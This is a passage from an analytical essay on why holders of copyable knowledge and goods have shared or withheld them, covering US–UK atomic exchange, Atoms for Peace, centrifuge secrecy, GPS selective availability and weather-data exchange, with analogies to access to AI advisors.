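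Domestic politics helps to explain why the law was so blunt. Congress was divided over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, and McMahon wanted civilians. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, opposed McMahon's bill partly because he thought its security provisions weak. Stricter secrecy was an obvious way to win over people who shared that worry. Once the rule was law, only Congress could change it, so a president who wanted to help Britain could do little. But domestic politics is a poor explanation for the refusals of early 1946, when the administration could still decide for itself.

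Under all three explanations, the United States would have refused Britain in 1946, so this case alone cannot show which motive was at work. It does show that a promise to share copyable knowledge can fail when nothing is in short supply, even between allies who have just won a war together. An optimist could reply that the United States stood to lose its monopoly, and that premise 3 applies only to holders who lose nothing by sharing. The case would then not contradict the premise, but the premise would exclude much of the knowledge that other countries most want.

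### Why exchange resumed

The United States could have relented after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, if its only aim had been to keep the bomb from the Soviets. Britain pressed for complete collaboration, including on weapons. But the United States already had what it wanted from the modus vivendi, and in February 1950 the British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, who had confessed to spying. Fuchs was head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, and had given the Soviets information about bomb design from his time at Los Alamos. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, wrote that the talks went into a "deep freezer". In October Bruno Pontecorvo, another physicist from Harwell, disappeared to the Soviet Union. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, defected in 1951.

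The evidence that fear of leaks discouraged sharing is strongest here, because there was a real leak and the talks collapsed as soon as it came out. The Soviets already had the basic design of an atomic bomb, but the United States was developing better weapons, so it still had plenty to protect.

Congress relaxed the rules in steps. Its *Public Law 235* (1951) let the government give other countries some Restricted Data under certain conditions. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954, reproduced in part in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended*, kept the general ban but allowed exceptions. These allowed a limited agreement with Britain on defence information, the UK Government's *Co-operation Regarding Atomic Information for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1955). The United States released a good deal of reactor knowledge to the world that same year, but Britain still could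 not get American weapon designs.

We would expect this gradual loosening if the older secrets were losing their value. But a decline in their value would not explain why exchange on weapon design resumed in 1958 and not several years earlier.

Britain tested an atomic bomb off Australia in October 1952, which may have given it something to trade for American knowledge. *Sharing Atom Secrets*, a newspaper article from that month in Papers Past, predicted that Britain would now offer to exchange information on very different terms, and called a change in American law almost certain. In April 1954, Churchill told Parliament that Britain and the United States still had no agreement to exchange information on the design or production of atomic weapons (Hansard, 1954). One reason may be that Britain's new knowledge was already out of date, since the United States had exploded a thermonuclear device,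 the forerunner of the hydrogen bomb, only a month after the British test.

Britain decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb too. Its first attempts, over the Pacific in May and June 1957, produced much smaller explosions than its scientists wanted. A test on 8 November 1957 succeeded, and more followed in 1958.

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that showed it could build missiles able to reach the United States. Harold Macmillan, now prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower: "What are we going to do about these Russians?" He suggested that the two countries pool their efforts, and on 25 October, in Washington, Eisenhower promised to encourage close collaboration between their scientists and engineers. Britain did not successfully test a hydrogen bomb that worked as intended until two weeks later, so that test cannot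 have caused the promise.

Sputnik probably influenced Congress more than it influenced Eisenhower. The historian Baylis notes that Eisenhower already regarded the 1946 Act as a mistake. The two governments had also resumed talks about nuclear strategy early in 1957, after a break during the Suez crisis. Britain was useful for its territory as well as its scientists. It had provided bases for American bombers since 1948 and had tentatively agreed in 1956 to accept American missiles.

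In the summer of 1958 Congress amended the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had already made substantial progress on atomic weapons, a condition only Britain met. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. CVCE's *US–UK mutual defence agreement (Washington, 3 July 1958)* (1958) describes the agreement's main subject as the exchange of classified information on the use and production of nuclear weapons. The two governments extended the agreement the following May, as Macmillan told Parliament (Hansard, 1959).

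Congress's condition fits two of the explanations equally well. An ally that already had the bomb would learn less from American designs, so the United States gave away less of its lead by sharing them, which lowered r in the decision rule. Such an ally could also send back useful results of its own, which raised b.

Earlier events suggest that neither a new threat nor a British bomb was enough by itself to restart the exchange. The Soviet test of 1949 was at least as great a shock as Sputnik, but Britain had no bomb then and was about to lose American trust over Fuchs. In 1952 Britain had a bomb, but the United States felt little need for its help. Both conditions held in 1957 and 1958, and exchange resumed. With so few episodes, we can't rule out that personal relations were the deciding factor. Macmillan was a wartime friend of Eisenhower's, and the president's adviser Lewis Strauss, who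 had resisted sharing for years, became more helpful after a briefing in London.

By the time Britain got the designs, it had spent more than ten years and a great deal of money working out much of the same knowledge itself. Sharing therefore saved Britain much less than it would have in 1946. Under the 1958 law, an ally that had not done this work could not get weapon designs at all.

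## Nuclear fuel, published reactor designs and controlled enrichment methods

While Britain waited for American weapon designs, the United States offered reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries, many of which had no nuclear industry. President Eisenhower announced the policy, soon known as Atoms for Peace, at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The United States sold and leased nuclear fuel, published much of what it knew about power reactors, and later tried to keep the best way of making fuel secret. Fuel is rival, while knowledge of how to build a reactor or make fuel is non-rival. If scarcity were the main obstacle to sharing, fuel should have been harder for other countries to get than either kind of knowledge.

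### Fissile material, enrichment and reprocessing

Fissile material can sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others. The two main kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while bomb makers usually want about 90 per cent. Plutonium forms inside a working reactor, and a chemical treatment called reprocessing separates it from the used fuel.

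A country that knows how to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel can make its own fissile material, for power stations or for bombs, and no longer needs a supplier. Suppliers therefore have both a commercial and a military reason to keep that knowledge to themselves.

### Uranium that few countries ordered

Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give uranium from their stockpiles to a new international agency. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* quotes advice from the president's aides to offer an amount that the United States could spare but that "it would be difficult for the Soviets to match". Such a gift improves the giver's position relative to its rival, so even a state that cared only about relative gains might make it.

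The United States first set aside 200 kilograms of uranium-235, and in February 1956 it added 40,000 kilograms, half of it for foreign buyers. According to Scientific American, the Soviet Union and its satellites were ineligible, as were Britain and Canada, which already made nuclear fuel. By July 1957 Eisenhower had announced a total of 100,000 kilograms, worth about $1.7 billion and divided equally between domestic and foreign use (*Statement by the President Announcing Determination Making Additional Uranium 235 Available*, American Presidency Project). He had also promised 5,000 kilograms of the foreign share to the new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Soviet Union offered the agency 50 kilograms and Britain offered 20.

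By the end of June 1959 the United States had delivered 286 kilograms of nuclear fuel abroad, less than 0.6 per cent of the 50,000 it had set aside. The figure comes from a secret progress report that Lay forwarded to the National Security Council (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*).

The gap came from weak demand, not a shortage of material. Natural uranium was in surplus worldwide, and the United States had enough enriched uranium to expand its arsenal from 841 nuclear weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960. But Western Europe had more coal than it could burn, and prospectors had found new oil and gas, so governments were in less of a hurry to build nuclear power stations. Most early customers wanted small research reactors, for which the United States typically supplied up to 6 kilograms at a time.

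Many poorer countries also lacked engineers. Time's *The Atom* said atomic power abroad was limited mainly by a lack of industrial and technical development, because the places that most needed the electricity were the least able to build and run reactors. By mid-1959 more than 1,000 foreigners had taken American nuclear courses, and the United States had awarded 19 grants of $350,000 each for research reactors. But the reactor projects cost $47 million in all, so the recipients had to find about 86 per cent of the money themselves.

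The United States had offered to sell or lease the uranium over several years as countries needed it, so it did not break a promise here. But because few countries asked, we don't know how it would have behaved if foreign orders had competed with its weapons programme.

Supplying fuel also gave a supplier more control over a customer than sharing knowledge did. A reactor uses up its fuel, so a supplier that came to distrust a customer could refuse the next delivery. Recipients had to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting rules meant to show that no material is being diverted to weapons. A supplier that had shared a method of making fuel had no later delivery to withhold. In this respect, being rival made fuel easier to share, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the optimist's argument.

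### What the United States published at Geneva

In August 1955, more than 1,400 delegates from 73 countries met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. As far as security allowed, American scientists presented full engineering details of nuclear plants running or under construction in the United States. They also flew in a small working reactor, let technically qualified visitors operate it, and then sold it to Switzerland for $180,000.

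Much of this material had been Restricted Data, secret by law, until Congress loosened the rules in 1954. By February 1956 officials had reviewed 25,000 technical reports. They released about a third completely and opened roughly another quarter to industry engineers with a limited security clearance.

The United States gave up less by publishing in 1955 than it would have ten years earlier, because Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union all had reactors by then. Krige also describes what it hoped to gain. The government was building up its nuclear arsenal rapidly and wanted the world to see it doing something constructive with the atom. It expected the Soviet Union to use nuclear technology to win over newly independent countries, and wanted to do so first. It also needed private American firms to invest in nuclear power, which they could hardly do while the technology was a military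 secret.

American officials also wanted to find out what others knew. In 1950 a panel advising the State Department had recommended, in a secret appendix, that scientists gather intelligence at international meetings through free and open discussion. Isidor Rabi, a physicist who helped plan the Geneva conference, had been on that panel. At Geneva the Americans were surprised by how competent the Soviet engineers were and how many students the Soviet Union was training. A Soviet physicist, Vladimir Veksler, described a huge, nearly finished particle accelerator. This alarmed an American colleague, Fred Seitz, who called for a Defense Department programme to keep the United States ahead.

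The leader in a field may also expect to make better use of published science than anyone else. When the Atomic Energy Commission debated in 1947 whether to send radioactive isotopes to foreign laboratories, most of its members were in favour, partly because they expected the United States, with its superior technology, to profit from the published results "more quickly and more fully than any other nation". The AI company with the most compute might reason similarly about publishing research, though the argument is weaker for a finished answer that anyone can use immediately.

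Sales were another motive. The American reactors ran on enriched uranium, while Britain, France and Canada were selling power reactors that used natural uranium. A customer who chose an American design would need a supplier of enriched fuel for as long as the reactor ran. Krige suggests that the United States promoted these designs partly to combine sharing with surveillance. Lay reported that American openness was also drawing British nuclear firms into partnerships with American ones, which annoyed the British government. Britain was less open. It sold some commercially sensitive reactor data to its own industry and would not give the same data to the United States for free, though there turned out to be little of it.

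The United States shared reactor knowledge even with its main rival by publishing it, which makes this the optimist's best case so far. But the United States expected publication to bring it customers, influence and intelligence, so the case is weak evidence that a holder will share knowledge when it merely loses nothing by doing so.

### The agreement to keep centrifuges secret

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 tends to move outwards, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant links thousands in a cascade. In 1960 an official told Congress that a cascade of 10,000 could make reactor fuel or, with different plumbing, bomb material.

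Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, traces American efforts to control the technology back to 1954, when Brazil tried to buy three small centrifuges from a German firm. The Allied authorities in occupied West Germany blocked the sale at the request of the United States. The State Department called it "contrary to U.S. interests", but Burr found no record explaining why. The machines would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, and Brazil got them a few years later anyway.

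Better centrifuges made the question more urgent. In December 1959, the Atomic Energy Commission's head of classification argued in *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* (Marshall, 1959) that the design should be kept secret so that it would not help an "unfriendly nation" make weapons. Two months later, Union Carbide estimated for the commission that making bomb material with centrifuges would take about five years for an industrial country such as Sweden, six and a half for one like Brazil, and eight, with outside help, for one like Egypt. A small plant would be easy to hide because it would need only about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for the older method of enrichment.

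American officials visited West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain in July 1960 and asked them to keep new centrifuge research secret, which Britain already did. The Germans worried that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme, which they had promised not to have. By early 1961 all four countries had joined what officials later called a gentlemen's agreement.

The safety motive fits this case well. The Soviet Union, America's main rival, already had the technology. Gernot Zippe, an engineer who had helped develop it there as a prisoner, had since repeated the work at the University of Virginia. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told a congressional committee that he was not worried about the Soviets. He instead named Japan, Israel, Egypt and Argentina, none of which could have competed with the United States in nuclear weapons. The policy also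 hindered large American companies such as General Electric, which McCone knew wanted to develop centrifuges without secrecy.

Some evidence also supports the advantage motive. A State Department official warned that German firms might see secrecy as a way for the United States to keep its monopoly on reactor fuel. McCone had suggested selling so much cheap American fuel that other countries would not bother to enter the business, which would have both protected American sales and slowed the spread of enrichment.

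The two motives are also hard to separate when the harm people fear is a loss of power. A new nuclear state might start a war or lose control of a weapon, which would endanger everyone, but it would also be harder for the United States to threaten. Officials who wanted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons could have been worried about either consequence.

### A. Q. Khan and the limits of a drawing

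Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, moved to the Netherlands in 1972 and worked for a contractor to the Dutch centrifuge programme. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan only about 15 years after the four governments had agreed on secrecy. The United States had cleared no more than about 600 people for centrifuge secrets by the end of 1966, but secrecy also depended on how careful every contractor in the other countries was.

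Pakistan needed equipment as well as the stolen documents to build a working plant. Khan's organisation bought the equipment abroad through secret networks, and Pakistan did not produce bomb-grade uranium until the 1980s. From 1987 Khan's network passed designs and equipment to Iran, and later to Libya and North Korea. Once Pakistan had a copy of the documents, the Dutch government could do little to prevent further transfers, just as the security agency in the decision rule could not control what its ally did with a description of a software flaw.

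Having the documents does not guarantee that a recipient can use them. Libya bought thousands of centrifuge parts and a bomb design, but still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003.

Part of this difficulty came from know-how that nobody had written down. In 1960 the leading Dutch centrifuge scientist, Jacob Kistemaker, told the Americans that Germany had published a lot of its research but not its practical know-how, which might be the key to restricting the technology. Marshall later told a senator that Brazil could not copy the centrifuges it had bought. Brazil had the machines, which contained more information than any drawing, but its engineers did not know how to make them.

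The best-known study of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers they interviewed at American weapons laboratories described relying on judgement that took years to acquire. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers retired without training successors, the skill could be partly lost, and later designers would have to reinvent it even if they had the documents.

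They also pointed out that countries which followed the United States did not build their first bombs much faster, even when they had information from earlier programs. Los Alamos opened in spring 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Britain's project took nearly six years, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. That comparison exaggerates the role of tacit knowledge, because Britain had less money and had to build its own plutonium plant, but scientists who had already seen a bomb designed still needed several years to do it again.

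Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reports that most of the explicit knowledge is available, and that tacit knowledge distinguishes successful programmes. States that built the bomb, or came close, almost always used their own scientists, many of whom had studied abroad. Some of the most useful things the United States shared under Atoms for Peace may therefore have been places on its training courses, and a place given to one person could not be given to another.

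### Whether the controls worked

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concludes that nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled parts. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives his count of 14 countries that succeeded with very modest technical and human resources. He found that access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, and he recommends paying more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

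*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* disagrees about the countries that have caused most concern. It says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea turned to illicit suppliers because they could not make centrifuges on their own. If so, export controls could have slowed them.

Both accounts may be partly right. A state may buy illegally because it cannot make a centrifuge, or because buying seems quicker. The purchase can also be a mistake. Khan sold Iran designs that needed more precise manufacturing than the simplest machines, and Burr notes that Kemp thinks Iran would have done better with a simpler type. Others believe Khan gave Iran a head start, so Iran's slow progress does not clearly show how much a copied design helps.

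The controls probably delayed some countries and raised their costs, but they did not contain the knowledge. A delay can still be valuable to a holder worried about safety, since governments change and inspections improve. It may also be all that a holder needs if its concern is keeping its lead.

### Rules for suppliers

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under its guidelines, first published in 1978, members were to show restraint in transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

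In June 2011 the group added criteria for these transfers. The recipient should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all members except five recognised nuclear powers give up nuclear weapons, and should be complying with it. The IAEA should not have found the recipient in serious breach of its safeguards. The recipient should also accept wider inspections under the Additional Protocol, or at least an approved regional arrangement in the meantime, an alternative that suited Argentina and Brazil. It should promise not to use the technology for explosives and should protect it properly. As we would expect from the safety motive, all of these conditions concern what the recipient might do with the technology, rather than whether it would be a commercial competitor.

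Knowledge of reprocessing was harder to control because scientists had published much of the basic chemistry at Geneva in 1955. Governments could still restrict plants, equipment and detailed designs, but not the chemistry that was already public.

The 2011 guidelines also ask exporters of enrichment plants to prevent customers from copying the plants. In what the industry calls a black box arrangement, the supplier installs and maintains sealed centrifuges, and the customer can run the plant without seeing the design. An AI company does something similar when it lets people use a model over the internet but keeps the weights on its own servers.

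The main Western supplier is Urenco, which grew out of the Treaty of Almelo. *Tracking the technology* (Nuclear Engineering International) explains that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the treaty in 1970 to develop and use centrifuges together. *Hybrid knowledge* (Krige, 2012) describes how American and British engineers had also worked together on a centrifuge in the 1960s. A few trusted allies could thus share the know-how while keeping it from everyone else.

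Even close allies such as the United States and France can't see inside the centrifuges they depend on at Urenco's New Mexico plant and France's main enrichment plant. One likely reason is commercial, since either country could become a serious competitor if it had the design. A more charitable reason, which probably also matters, is that every additional person with access might steal the design, as A. Q. Khan did. That risk would exist even with a customer that nobody distrusted. The secrecy can't be meant to keep either country from building a bomb, because both have had nuclear weapons for decades.

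Commercial interest can also lead companies to develop risky technologies. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* discusses GE Hitachi's plan to enrich uranium with lasers. The company stood to profit considerably if the method was cheaper than centrifuges. Consumers would have gained little, because enrichment typically accounts for no more than 5 per cent of the cost of electricity. The risk of spreading the technology, meanwhile, was very hard to estimate.

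### Statistical studies of nuclear sharing

In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) tested whether states help others towards nuclear weapons for strategic or economic reasons. He compiled data on "sensitive nuclear assistance", which covers state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade fissile material and facilities for making it (Wilson Center, *Book Discussion*). He then compared cases in which a capable supplier gave such help with cases in which it did not.

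Kroenig expected a state to refuse to help if it was strong enough to send forces against the recipient, since a nuclear weapon would protect the recipient from such an attack. He expected a state to be more willing if it shared an enemy with the recipient, and less willing if it depended on a superpower for its security. The data supported this strategic explanation but not an economic one. France's help to Israel in the 1950s and 1960s fits the theory well. Strategic Studies Quarterly notes that both countries regarded Nasser's Egypt as an enemy, and France was not vulnerable to American pressure.

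Kroenig's result suggests that suppliers' decisions depended more on the strategic effects of a transfer than on the money they could earn from it. A strong state lost some of its freedom to act when a weaker one got the bomb, while a state that shared an enemy with the recipient could gain from the same transfer.

Kroenig's result is tentative because only about a dozen states or pairs of states account for the known cases, and recoding a few could change it. The Pakistan case is the most doubtful. Kroenig treats its transfers as state policy, but if Khan was selling mainly for money while his government ignored it, they are evidence for an economic motive. Broad measures such as a country's income or trade may also miss the relevant commercial interest, which could be that of one struggling reactor company with friends in government. For the question of copying, the main limitation is that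 his definition combines rival material with non-rival designs, so his result does not show whether states guard one more closely than the other.

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied ordinary civilian nuclear cooperation, using agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He too found that politics mattered. Suppliers tended to sign with allies and with the enemies of their enemies, and democracies tended to sign with other democracies. In *Spreading Temptation*, published the same year, he used more than 2,000 agreements and found that countries that had received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced a military threat.

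Counting agreements can give a misleading picture of what countries received, however, because an agreement is only a promise. Lay's report lists research agreements with Nicaragua and Guatemala, neither of which ever built a reactor. Weapons programmes may also lead to agreements, rather than the reverse, since a government that already wants a bomb has reason to ask for civilian help. Kroenig argued in separate work that sensitive assistance helps countries get weapons and that ordinary civilian cooperation matters much less. If so, the United States was roughly right to publish reactor designs while restricting enrichment.

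According to both studies, suppliers chose recipients mainly for political reasons. In 1958, an American ally with a modest budget had a better chance of getting American reactor technology than a rich neutral state did. Alliances may also matter more than wealth for access to an AI advisor.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear rules work as an export cartel, which requires its members to control something nobody else can get. Fissile material meets that condition, but the article finds nothing in AI that does. Computer chips come closest, and smugglers have reportedly taken advanced ones to China despite export controls.

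Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks advanced AI chips can be controlled much as nuclear supplies are. He notes that each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas only one to three companies control many of the steps in making these chips. He proposes letting countries import the chips only if they accept inspections, much as countries had to accept safeguards to get American uranium.

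Which of them is right depends on whether the recipient wants a stored or a fresh answer. Producing fresh answers requires advanced chips, so a supplier could threaten to stop chip deliveries, as the United States did with nuclear fuel. A stored answer doesn't require those chips, and nobody can cut off a recipient that has already saved it. The nuclear record therefore suggests that a cautious holder would rather sell continuing access than hand over copies.

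AI Frontiers also points out that having even one crude nuclear weapon greatly changes a country's position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. Holders of most AI answers therefore have less to fear from a single leak than the governments that guarded centrifuges did. The history of nuclear secrecy is a poor guide to how readily most AI answers would be shared, though a few might be as dangerous as a weapon design.

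Tacit knowledge also makes the comparison uncertain. American officials could publish reactor papers knowing that few readers could build a reactor from them. Publishing would have been riskier if the papers had worked like software, which does the same thing for everyone who runs it. When an AI answer is software, a holder concerned about safety or about keeping an advantage therefore has more reason to withhold it than the United States had to withhold a drawing. An answer about running a factory is closer to the nuclear case. The recipient could ask the AI advisor why a machine keeps failing, which isn't possible with a drawing, but the recipient's engineers would still have to learn to build and run the machine.

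## Satellite navigation and weather data: copyable goods that were shared

The United States guarded its centrifuge designs closely, but it lets the whole world use a navigation system it built for its armed forces. Most countries also share their weather observations with one another, though the data is useful to armies as well as farmers. These are the best historical cases for the optimistic view that freely copyable AI advice would be shared readily. Both goods are non-rival and could help an enemy, yet their holders have shared them for decades, mostly free of charge.

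### How one signal serves every receiver

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of satellites, originally 24 and now 31, that continuously broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver measures how long each message took to arrive and uses this to calculate its distance from each satellite. With four satellites, it can calculate its own position and correct its clock. Receivers send nothing back, so additional users can't overload the satellites as they can a rack of AI chips.

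Almost all of the cost is therefore fixed. Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995), in *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System*, put the cost of developing GPS at about $10 billion. By 2000 the United States was spending about $500 million a year to run and modernise it. With more than 4 million receivers in use, that was less than $125 per receiver that year.

The GPS satellites sent an open signal for civilians and an encrypted one for the military. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the designers had expected the civilian signal to be accurate to about 100 metres and the military one to about 10. But the civilian signal was accurate to about 30 metres, and often better. An enemy with an ordinary receiver could have had nearly the accuracy that the Pentagon wanted for its own forces.

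From March 1990 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, a practice called selective availability. *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a US government briefing paper, explains that the satellites altered their clock signals and the orbits they reported, following a code that let authorised users remove the errors. Tiny clock errors were enough because a radio signal travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. A clock that is wrong by 100 billionths of a second makes a satellite seem 30 metres nearer or farther than it is. Under selective availability, civilian positions were accurate to about 100 metres, 95 per cent of the time.

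The United States turned the errors off in September 1990, as it prepared for the Gulf War, and turned them back on in July 1991. It probably turned them off because many American troops were carrying civilian receivers, so a policy meant to protect American forces in wartime had become a hindrance to them in the first war after it began.

### Why the United States stopped degrading the signal

In March 1996 the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* committed the United States to providing a free civilian service worldwide and announced the government's intention to end selective availability, the deliberate errors in the civilian signal, within a decade. The government stopped adding the errors on the night of 1 May 2000, about six years before the decade was up.

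*Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* compares readings from a fixed station in Erlanger, Kentucky, on 1 May and 3 May. Between those dates, the radius containing 95 per cent of the station's calculated positions shrank from 45.0 metres to 6.3 metres. Officials gave the public more cautious figures, 100 metres before and 10 to 20 after, and most people did have simpler receivers than the one in Kentucky.

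Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, gave transport safety, science and commerce as reasons for the decision. The White House expected the market for GPS applications to double in three years, from $8 billion to over $16 billion (*Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)*, 2000). It credited the system's dominance to the American policy of giving away the signal and the design specification for receivers. It also expected American firms, which led the industry, to win much of the new business.

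The military reason was that the United States had found another way to stop an enemy from using GPS. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defence, said in the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) that the government had refused to end selective availability until it could deny the signal in one region without affecting it elsewhere. The last convincing test came shortly before February 2000. Money would not describe the method, but said that a user in Berlin or Athens would have no problem during a conflict in the Balkans. Congress had also pushed for this capability, through a clause in UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report* that banned selective availability from May 1996 unless the Pentagon submitted a plan for denying GPS to hostile forces.

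Selective availability was also losing its effect. Differential GPS uses a ground station at a precisely known location, which compares that location with its GPS reading and broadcasts the correction to nearby receivers. This brought civilian accuracy to between 1 and 7 metres, better than ending selective availability alone would have achieved. The US Coast Guard ran such a network and the aviation authority was building another, so the government was paying to remove errors it was itself adding. Russia's system, GLONASS, also broadcast a signal without deliberate errors.

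The National Research Council concluded in 1995 that these alternatives had already undermined selective availability, and recommended turning it off immediately. It pointed out that an enemy could do a lot of damage with weapons accurate to 100 metres, so the military would need to jam the civilian signal in a war anyway. Defence officials replied that most enemies would use ordinary receivers because they were easier, and that American forces could jam or destroy correction stations.

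A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the argument was so much easier to settle in 2000. Let D be the harm an enemy could do with accurate positions, p the chance that it could get them without an undegraded GPS signal, and m the chance that the United States could jam whatever it used. If the two chances are independent, ending selective availability adds an expected harm of

D(1 − p)(1 − m).

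Suppose D is 100. A critic of selective availability who puts p at 0.8 expects ending it to add 20 units of harm without jamming, while a defence official who puts p at 0.3 expects 70. If jamming works nine times in ten, the critic expects 2 and the official 7. They still disagree about substitutes, but both can now accept the change for a modest commercial gain. Officials at the briefing knew of no opposition to the change at home or abroad.

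Reporters at the briefing suspected other motives. One asked about competing systems, and James Baker, who headed the government's ocean and weather agency, said they were "not really a driver". Another pointed out that the United States would be seeking support for a new GPS signal at an international conference on radio frequencies, due to open a week later. Money denied that the conference was the motivation. The date of the final test supports Money on the timing, but Baker's answer is harder to accept as an explanation of the whole policy. Five years earlier, the National Research Council had listed the chance to prevent rival systems among the benefits of ending selective availability. Pace and colleagues, in a study the White House had requested, had warned that foreign alternatives would appear if the United States became an unreliable steward of GPS.

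### What the United States kept back

The encrypted military signal remained closed to the public. *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), describes a newer version, the M-code, and satellites planned for launch from 2027 that can concentrate it on a chosen region when an enemy tries to jam it. Dozens of approved countries can buy military receivers. The United States therefore promises the free service only to civilians outside war zones, and it can still jam civilian reception inside them.

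The US government has kept its word within those limits. Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it could easily have justified a return to secrecy, it repeated that it had no intention of using selective availability again. In 2007 it decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the feature, so a later president could not simply turn it back on.

Europe built its own system, Galileo, anyway. EU Space describes a similar division, with a free service for everyone and an encrypted one for government-authorised users. A phone that can receive both systems would lose much less if the United States degraded GPS today, so Washington would gain less from doing it.

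GPS resembles access to a hosted AI advisor more than it resembles a published answer. Its users depend on a broadcast that the United States can change at any moment, much as a reactor depends on its fuel supplier. That control may partly explain why the United States was willing to share GPS.

### Why weather observations are worth more when pooled

Weather that moves at 50 kilometres an hour covers 6,000 kilometres in five days, so forecasters in Lisbon need Sunday's measurements from the far side of the Atlantic to predict Friday's weather. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, sets out which measurements countries must exchange. WMO's *Annex I to Resolution 40 (Cg-XII)* calls for enough data to describe the atmosphere at a scale of about 200 kilometres. One measuring point for every square of that size would mean nearly 13,000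 points worldwide, of which Portugal would supply two or three. By sharing data from those few, Portugal gets data from thousands of others that it could not have afforded to set up or, in most places, been allowed to.

In the decision rule, b is large for each country because its neighbours' data improve its own forecasts, and r is low or negative in peacetime. Even the United States and the Soviet Union shared weather data despite their rivalry. Both took part in the World Weather Watch, a WMO programme that began in the 1960s and combined observations from across the world.

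During the Second World War, the countries at war stopped exchanging weather observations with their enemies and encrypted the reports they sent to their own forces. Weather reaches Europe mostly from the west, so Germany lost much of its warning of approaching weather. It sent aircraft and submarines into the Atlantic to take measurements, and in 1943 a submarine crew secretly set up an automatic weather station on the coast of Labrador. The Allies had far better coverage of the ocean, which helped them find the short break in the storms that they used for the Normandy landings in June 1944. Atlantic measurements were as easy to copy as they had been in 1938, but sharing them could now help an enemy choose when to attack.

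### The dispute over selling weather data

The free exchange of weather data nearly ended in peacetime too, for commercial reasons. Zillman (2019), in *Origin, Impact and Aftermath of WMO Resolution 40*, describes how governments began in the 1980s to expect their weather services to behave more like businesses. A service that has to sell forecasts to airlines has a new reason to dislike free exchange, because a foreign competitor that gets its observations for nothing can offer the same airlines a cheaper forecast. Services that had cooperated for a century started to restrict their data, and by the early 1990s, Zillman writes, WMO was on the verge of an international "data war".

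WMO's members settled the matter at their congress in June 1995, after three weeks of talks. *Resolution 40* divides data into two classes. Members "shall" provide essential data, which others need to protect life and property, without charge or conditions. They "should" also provide additional data, but can attach conditions to it. Zillman, who was WMO's first vice-president at that congress and so not a detached observer, remembers delegates standing to applaud as the president brought down the gavel. He also admits that the guidance on commercial relations was somewhat ambiguous and that WMO spent much of the next decade clarifying it.

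The congress approved a broader policy in October 2021. WMO (2021) explains that exchange had to be strengthened because demand for data had grown enormously. The new policy keeps the two levels of obligation, now called core and recommended data, and explicitly includes the ocean for the first time. According to GOOS, the international ocean observing system, members must exchange the physical measurements that the system collects, such as temperature, while sharing most biological measurements is only recommended. Under either policy, a country that cannot afford weather stations has little data to share, even if it is willing.

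The 1995 compromise resembles the American one over GPS. In both cases, the holders gave away the part of the good that was most useful to everybody and kept some control over the part that gave them an advantage over others.

### Who can use AI weather forecasts in 2026

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an organisation funded by European governments, used to charge for much of its data. Its member states decided in December 2019 to phase out these charges, and ECMWF removed the last of them on 1 October 2025, a year earlier than planned.

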